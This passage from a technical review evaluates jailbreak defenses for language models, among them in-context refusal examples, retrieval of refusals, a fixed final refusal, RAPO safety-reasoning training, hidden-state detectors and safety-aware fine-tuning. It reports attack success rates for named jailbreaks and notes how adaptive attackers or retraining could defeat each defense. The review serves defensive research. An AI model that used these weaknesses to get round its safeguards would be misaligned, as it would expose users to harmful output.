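The benefit for role-style prompts is less reliable than the abstract suggests. It appeared on AdvBench in models that answered without reasoning first. Averaged over all four test sets, with the reasoning model included, refusals lowered the share of safe responses by 0.9 points for role-style prompts and 4.0 points for task-style ones. The standard deviation was 5.4 points in both cases, so the results varied widely across models and test sets.

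The system prompts produced most of the improvement on their own. On Qwen3-8B, a two-sentence role prompt raised the share of safe responses to jailbroken AdvBench requests from 75.6% to 98.8%. Adding refusals then lowered it to 96.9%. All six jailbreaks were fixed templates, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against every version. Still, a developer who compares ICD only with an undefended model could credit it with protection that a two-sentence instruction would also provide.

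### Choosing refusals to suit the request

Wei has worked on a fix for one of these problems. A fixed pair of refusals shows the model how to treat plainly worded requests, but a new jailbreak may look nothing like them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, saw this problem with Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024. Across three models, Skeleton Key succeeded 53% of the time with no defense and about 41% with ICD. Using refusals of a different jailbreak in the examples didn't help.

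Their method, Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), keeps a large pool of refusals and picks the most relevant ones for each request:

1. The developer fills the pool with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal.
2. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests and adds these disguised requests to the pool, again paired with refusals. The experiments used 100 per jailbreak.
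3. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, compares each user's message with every request in the pool.
4. The system puts the closest matches, four by default, in the prompt with their refusals, and the model then answers the user.

In the second step, the model sees a refusal of a request in the same disguise, which ICD does not provide. For two of the three new jailbreaks, the search almost always found matching examples once the pool held only 8 to 16 of them. The table gives the average ASR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. TAP, which is related to PAIR, explores several rewrites at once, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task. The last three rows show the attacks that the researchers treated as newly discovered.

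| Attack | No defense | ICD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| 50 harmful examples | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

SCR had the lowest average against every attack. The margins are less precise than the reported decimals because the last three rows use 100 test prompts per attack. At that sample size, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The paper also gives two values for Qwen's ASR in the same four-example setup against ReNeLLM, 15% in one place and 21% in another.

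It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing better examples. SCR surrounds its examples with instructions to answer safely and ethically, and Chen, Wei and colleagues didn't test those instructions alone. In Wang's experiments, refusals usually weakened task-style instructions like these.

The results for new jailbreaks apply only after someone has identified the jailbreak and added it to the pool. Until then, only the general refusals protect users. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who knows about the pool and could look for wording that retrieves the wrong examples. PAIR, which at least responds to the model's replies, remained the second most successful attack against SCR.

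The defense needs much more computing time and memory than ICD. On a standard knowledge test, computing time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. GPU memory nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, because the embedding model has to run as well. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by about a point or less on average. Coding scores changed more, rising on one of the two models with usable scores and falling on the other.

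None of those tests measures over-refusal, which SCR seems especially likely to cause. Its pool contains only refusals, so even a harmless message brings the four most similar ones into the prompt. If someone asks how to kill a computer process, the prompt could include four refusals about killing. The model may well distinguish between the two, but a developer would need to check.

The results in the ICD column also differ from those in the retest by Chen and colleagues. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench requests with dozens of harmful examples in the prompt. ICD lowered the ASR from 34.5% to 14.5% in the test Wei worked on, but only from 63.5% to 55.0% in the retest. The teams used different classifiers to judge the answers and probably different refusals. ICD's measured effect evidently depends heavily on such choices, so a figure from one setup can't be assumed to hold in another.

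### Putting the refusal last

Wei's 2023 paper suggests in one sentence that developers could place the safe examples after the existing conversation instead of before it. Chen and colleagues built a defense, SafeEnd, on nearly this idea. It puts a single example of a refusal after the user's latest message, the position that worked best in their test. The example comes from earlier research on repairing models with a single training example, and it stays the same for every model and attack.

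In the tests where ICD achieved so little, SafeEnd lowered the average ASR to about 2% on all four models and the ASR of the conversational attacks to zero. Even with up to 256 harmful examples in the prompt, the ASR stayed at or below about 4%. SafeEnd's single example added 0.05 seconds to a long query on Llama, while ICD's ten examples added 0.3 seconds.

Unlike the original work on ICD, this study measured over-refusal. On XSTest, the rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. On OKTest, a similar collection, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. Scores for mathematics, reasoning and long documents fell by less than a point. If these results hold, SafeEnd makes much better use of one refusal than ICD does.

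There are two reasons to wait for someone else to reproduce these results. First, the paper gives some of the same undefended figures for different attacks, which leaves the strength of the main attack in doubt. The 39.5% on Qwen is for 32 harmful examples in the main comparison but for 256 in the discussion of longer attacks, and Llama's 63.5% is given for both 32 and 64 examples. Second, a drop to exactly zero for two quite different conversational attacks on four models is unusual enough to be worth checking.

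The researchers report no attack designed specifically to defeat SafeEnd. The final refusal is the same every time, so an attacker who learned of it could write a message that prepares the model for it. The ASR against ICD was many times higher under adaptive attack than with a transferred suffix, and there is no particular reason to expect a fixed example at the end to avoid the same problem.

### What a defender should measure

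Testers should first check whether the example refusals add anything by running the actual chatbot with and without them. The chatbot should have its own system prompt, and its reasoning mode should be on if users will have it on. Testers should also compare a version with a short safety instruction in place of the refusals and one with the refusals after the user's message. The test requests should come from a different source than the examples.

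Testers should then run the attacks against each of these versions with the defense in place, using prompts up to the product's length limit and conversations of several turns. The number of attempts also matters, because few attackers give up after one refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts aren't independent.

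Over-refusal needs a separate test, preferably with harmless messages from the product's users as well as a public collection such as XSTest. Even a small rise in over-refusal can outweigh the benefit, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 2% of the rest merely look harmful. If every harmful request comes with a PAIR-style jailbreak, Vicuna's figures imply that two example refusals in the prompt would prevent 11 harmful answers and turn away about 140 people with legitimate questions. That could be a good trade for a chatbot that might otherwise give dangerous technical help, and a poor one if the worst it would produce is an insult.

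## Training and inspecting models for safety

ICD relies on refusals that a developer chose in advance. In later papers, Wei and various co-authors explore defenses based on the model itself, such as having it judge its own answers, training it, and reading the internal activity behind its replies.

### Learning from judged answers

In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), including Wei, asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn in context from judgments of its own earlier answers. They call this in-context alignment. A model that corrects itself has no example of the right response in its prompt, only its earlier answer and a judgment of that answer that may itself be wrong.

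Real language is too complicated for a proof, so they use a regression problem instead. The request is a vector $x$ of length 1, and the right answer is $W^*x$ for some unknown matrix $W^*$. The context contains several attempted answers, each with a reward, and the network has to work out from the rewards which attempts to move toward. Suppose there are two answers and $y_1$ has the higher reward. A standard loss for learning from preferences, the Bradley-Terry loss, is then

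$$L(W) = -\ln \frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2} + e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the prediction $Wx$ by

$$2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1 - y_2)$$

where $\beta_2$ is the probability that the current $W$ gives to $y_2$ being the better answer. The prediction moves in the direction that leads from the worse answer to the better one, and it moves furthest when it currently favors the worse one.

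According to the theorem, a single attention layer with two heads can carry out this step. Attention lets each position in the text draw on other positions, and each head does this differently. One head picks out the answer with the highest reward, and the other averages the answers, weighted by how close they are to the current prediction. The construction needs softmax attention, which can put nearly all its weight on one item. Earlier theories of in-context learning often used linear attention, which is poorly suited to picking out the best answer. Ranking $N$ answers takes $N-1$ blocks, each with three heads and a feed-forward part, which processes every position separately. Each block handles the best remaining answer and then removes it from the ranking.

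The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training a language model would find them. Small networks trained on the regression problem needed most of the parts used in the proof. They failed without the feed-forward part, did badly with linear attention or a single head, and gained nothing from more than three heads. The proof uses 19 blocks to rank 20 answers, but the trained networks improved little beyond 15 layers, so they may have been using another method.

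The quality of the verdicts matters in both theory and practice. Random rewards made the small networks much less accurate. In a test of social bias, Vicuna kept improving for up to three rounds when the researchers supplied correct verdicts, but got worse after about one round when it relied on its own.

Aligned models are usually good at recognizing harmful text, so having them check their own answers seemed a promising defense against jailbreaks. In Checking-as-Context, the model answers a request, judges whether its answer was harmful, and then revises it. On 100 AdvBench requests to Vicuna, this lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 1% for GCG and from 91% to 29% for AutoDAN. On Llama-2, both fell to zero. The last step in these tests only asked the model to refine its answer. When the researchers instead repeated the original request after the check, AutoDAN still succeeded 80%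 to 88% of the time on Vicuna, presumably because this repeated the jailbreak as well.

These were probably not adaptive attacks. In the same table, GCG succeeds 4% of the time against ICD on Vicuna, but in Wei's 2023 experiments it succeeded 75% of the time when the search ran with ICD's example refusals in the prompt. The suffixes in the later test probably came from a search on the undefended model. The experiment is also weak evidence for the theory, since a model that simply obeyed an instruction to fix a harmful answer would do just as well.

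### Does more safety reasoning cause refusals?

A large reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. In *RAPO*, Wei and colleagues treat this chain of thought as context the model writes for itself. If the chain of thought contains enough safe reasoning (text assessing whether the request is harmful), the model should refuse for much the same reason that it learns from judged answers.

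Their theorem represents a jailbreak as an equal mixture of one harmful goal and $k$ harmless concepts, such as a role-play or a coding task. The model's internal detector gives the harmful goal a score of $\delta$ on its own but gives the mixture only $\delta/(k+1)$. Each step of safe reasoning makes the detector more sensitive, at a rate $\eta$. For the score to get back to $\delta$, the number of steps $t$ must satisfy

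$$t \ge \frac{\delta}{\eta(1-\delta)}\,k$$

The amount of safe reasoning needed grows at least linearly with the number of concepts wrapped around the harmful goal. When $\delta$ and $\eta$ are both 0.5, each added concept requires two more steps.

The linear growth follows directly from the assumption that wrapping dilutes the signal while the refusal threshold stays fixed. The proof also assumes that every step of safe reasoning has already identified the harmful goal. Identifying that goal is the hard part when the disguise is good, and a model that has done it once might not need to do it again.

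The researchers then measured safe reasoning in Qwen-3-1.7B on StrataSword, a set of jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity.

| StrataSword level | Average thinking, in tokens | Safe reasoning in refusals | Safe reasoning in successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| 3 (hardest) | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

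At every level, safe reasoning made up a larger share of the thinking in refusals than in successful attacks. But the theorem is about the amount of safe reasoning, not its share, and total thinking tripled from the easiest level to the hardest. If refusals involved thinking of average length, they contained about 204 tokens of safe reasoning at level 1 and 272 at level 3. On that estimate, the amount rose by about a third even though the share fell by more than half.

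These figures don't show that safe reasoning causes refusals. The researchers counted every sentence that contained any of about two dozen strings, including "harm", "illegal", "cannot" and "can't". A model that is already going to refuse tends to write that it cannot help, which raises the count regardless of what caused the refusal. The method also matches parts of words, so it counts any sentence with "whatever", which contains "hate".

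Experiments that change the thinking provide better evidence of cause. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to push it toward compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. The written thinking therefore helps sustain a refusal, though this doesn't establish that more of it would help more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several partly aligned reasoning models, an internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the thinking. A model with that problem could assess a request correctly and still answer it, and a longer assessment might not help.

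### Rewarding the analysis and the answer

RAPO, short for Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, trains a model to begin its thinking with a safety analysis whose length suits the request. It has two stages:

1. In a supervised warm-up, the base model writes a safety analysis for each of 400 jailbreak prompts and 400 harmless ones. Its instructions ask for two or three sentences at the lowest level of complexity and at least eight at the highest. The model then continues from the analysis to an answer, and the researchers train it on the complete result.
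2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training favors those with higher rewards. The analysis earns 1 if it suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it isn't a safety analysis. The answer earns 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

The base model also acts as the judge. Its instructions define a prompt's complexity largely by length, with one-sentence questions at the bottom and prompts of more than four sentences near the top. The judge also scores the analysis mainly by its number of sentences. The reward therefore encourages longer analyses of longer prompts, but not necessarily deeper analyses of more deceptive ones. If the judge doesn't recognize a disguised request as complex, the model trained on its scores will learn the same weakness.

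For the final tests, the researchers used a separate classifier to check both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. The table gives results before and after training. IPO, which trains a model on corrected versions of its unsafe reasoning, was the strongest competing method on WildJailbreak.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | ASR with IPO | Compliance with harmless XSTest requests | Score on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) |
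|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 62.3% → 7.4% | 16.9% | 99.2% → 90.4% | 63.0% → 60.3% |
| Qwen-1.7B | 70.9% → 15.8% | 20.7% | 97.6% → 91.2% | 41.9% → 41.1% |
| DeepSeek distillation (1.5B) | 68.7% → 5.6% | 18.2% | 96.0% → 93.6% | 31.2% → 30.3% |

These are large improvements, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that Qwen-8B failed to help with rose from less than one in 100 to nearly one in ten. The jailbreaks used in reinforcement learning also came from WildTeaming, the project that produced WildJailbreak, so the WildJailbreak test was closer to the training data than a new attack would be. On SorryBench, a different collection of disguised requests, Qwen-8B's ASR fell from 16.6% to 2.7%.

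An experiment on Qwen-1.7B that removed one reward at a time is better evidence of cause than the keyword counts. After the warm-up, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 36.1%. It fell to 34.4% with only the reward for analysis added, 22.3% with only the reward for the answer, and 15.8% with both. Better analysis seems to help a model that is also learning to refuse, but it had very little effect on its own. Safe reasoning may also explain some of the warm-up's effect, but the warm-up trained the model on complete answers too, so the contribution of the analysis is hard to isolate.

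The adaptive tests used PAIR and TAP, with a Qwen-1.7B that had not been trained with RAPO rewriting the requests. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the ASR of the RAPO-trained Qwen-1.7B rose from 0% to 17% with PAIR and 19% with TAP. The DeepSeek model's ASR rose from 9% to 15% and 14%. Attackers have access to far more capable models than Qwen-1.7B, so a serious attacker could probably achieve much higher rates.

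RAPO also hasn't been tested on requests whose harm is apparent only when the model combines separate pieces of a long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two other safety-trained reasoning models on such requests. One used STAR-1, a method that RAPO outperformed on WildJailbreak. Both models were safe in every case where the harmful request was explicit, but they were less reliable when they had to infer it.

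This kind of protection may also be possible without long analyses. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes training a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. The resulting models refused most harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones. A direct comparison with RAPO would help show how much the length of the analysis matters.

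### Reading danger from a model's internals

A safeguard can also look for signs of harm in the numbers a model computes as it reads. These numbers, the hidden states, form a long vector for each token at each layer. Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, use them to build a small map of safe and unsafe states:

1. They run safe and harmful texts through the model and record the hidden states at its middle layer. The safe texts come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the harmful ones come from AdvBench.
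2. Principal component analysis finds the eight directions along which these states vary most. This reduces a vector of several thousand numbers to eight.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into 32 groups. Each group's safety score is the proportion of safe texts in it.
4. From the safe texts alone, the researchers estimate how often the model moves from one group to another as it reads. An unusual move counts as a warning.
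5. For a new message, they add up the safety scores of the last three groups and the probabilities of the two moves between them. If the total is below a threshold, the system refuses. It checks again after the model has written an answer.

On new texts from the same two collections, ReGA averaged an AUROC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations across six models. AUROC is the probability that a random safe text gets a safer score than a random harmful one. The table shows how often ReGA flagged other inputs at two thresholds, one chosen for overall accuracy and the other to avoid false alarms.

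| Input | Flagged, accuracy threshold | Flagged, false-alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and conversations | 3% | 1% |
| Harmful ones from other collections | 87% | 83% |
| Jailbreak prompts, average of four kinds | 35% | 27% |
| WildJailbreak prompts alone | 14% | 9% |

ReGA adds only about 0.01 seconds per prompt, so it could be a useful first filter for undisguised harmful requests, though an aligned model already refuses many of those. ReGA misses about two-thirds of the jailbreaks, so the researchers' claim that it detects them "to a notable extent" seems overstated.

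Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied a simpler, related method called probing, which trains a small classifier (a probe) on a model's hidden states, in this case the state at the last token of the prompt. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they had been trained on, but their accuracy on harmful prompts from two other collections was between 0% and 43% across seven models.

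To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their structure, accuracy rose again, to 83% to 100%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful prompts in the training data are typically phrased. They also responded to trigger words, and misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

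When the researchers asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models were at least 96% accurate on all four collections tested, so the probes failed to use information that the models had.

This weakens the case for ReGA but doesn't refute it. ReGA also learns from collections in which harm and style are correlated, and principal component analysis has no way to separate the two. Using the middle layer doesn't solve the problem, because probes trained there also failed on new collections. ReGA's own results fit the same explanation. It caught 72% of requests for hate speech, which often contain telltale words, but only 36% of requests for unqualified advice, which often don't.

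ReGA flagged 81% of HarmBench requests, compared with 56% for a classifier trained on the same hidden states, but it raised slightly more false alarms. Part of this success could still come from the style of the requests, because ReGA's training set, AdvBench, consists of plainly worded commands, as does much of HarmBench. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were tested on a different style from the one they were trained on. Running ReGA on the harmless rewrites and on XSTest would help settle the question. Until someone does, its high AUROC is poor evidence that it recognizes harm. The drop in refusal signal at the end of a model's thinking calls for the same caution, because researchers also measured it with a probe.

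### Keeping refusals through fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune aligned models on their own data, which can make the models less safe even if the data contains nothing harmful. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), with Wei as a joint first author, looked for the reason in the gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction of change that improves the model on Alpaca with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 in many layers, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity near zero. A plausible explanation is that Alpaca mostly shows an assistant following instructions, so training on it also makes a model slightly more likely to comply with harmful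 requests.

Their method, Safety-Aware Probing (SAP), changes each training step to counteract this. Its "probe" isn't a classifier but a small temporary change $v$ to the hidden states in the middle layers. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss on the developer's data, and $L_{\text{refuse}}$ and $L_{\text{harm}}$ the losses on refusals and harmful answers to the same harmful requests. For current parameters $W$, each step does the following:

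1. It finds a small move toward harmful behavior:
$$h = \epsilon\,\nabla_W\big[L_{\text{refuse}}(W) - L_{\text{harm}}(W)\big]$$
2. Starting from $v = 0$, it finds a change to the hidden states that would make this move worse for the developer's task:
$$v = \beta\,\nabla_v\big[L_{\text{task}}(W+h, v) - L_{\text{task}}(W, v)\big]$$
3. It updates the model on the developer's data with that change in place:
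$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\nabla_W L_{\text{task}}(W, v)$$

Here $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. SAP uses the harmful move $h$ only to find a setting in which ordinary training is less likely to move the model in that direction, and never applies $h$ to the model. The finished model runs without $v$.

The researchers tested three models on 1,000 harmful requests. On average, 32.5% of answers were unsafe before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca and 23.1% after fine-tuning with SAP. The best competing method reached 25.9%. Performance on the developer's task was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Because the unsafe rate fell below its starting point, SAP must have added some safety training, through its 50 pairs of safe and harmful responses, as well as preserving the existing refusals. Each training step took about 2.5 times as long as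 usual, but memory use hardly changed.

SAP also helped when a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, with 29.1% of Llama-2's answers unsafe, compared with 47.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. In an adaptive test, the attacker continued training a SAP-trained model with the sign of $v$ reversed, and the share of unsafe answers rose only from under 24% to 27.6%.

A simpler attack, fine-tuning the released model directly on harmful data, was more effective and shrank SAP's advantage to about 5% after 100 steps. SAP is therefore most useful to a developer who controls the training, including a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data. It offers little protection once someone else can download and retrain the model.
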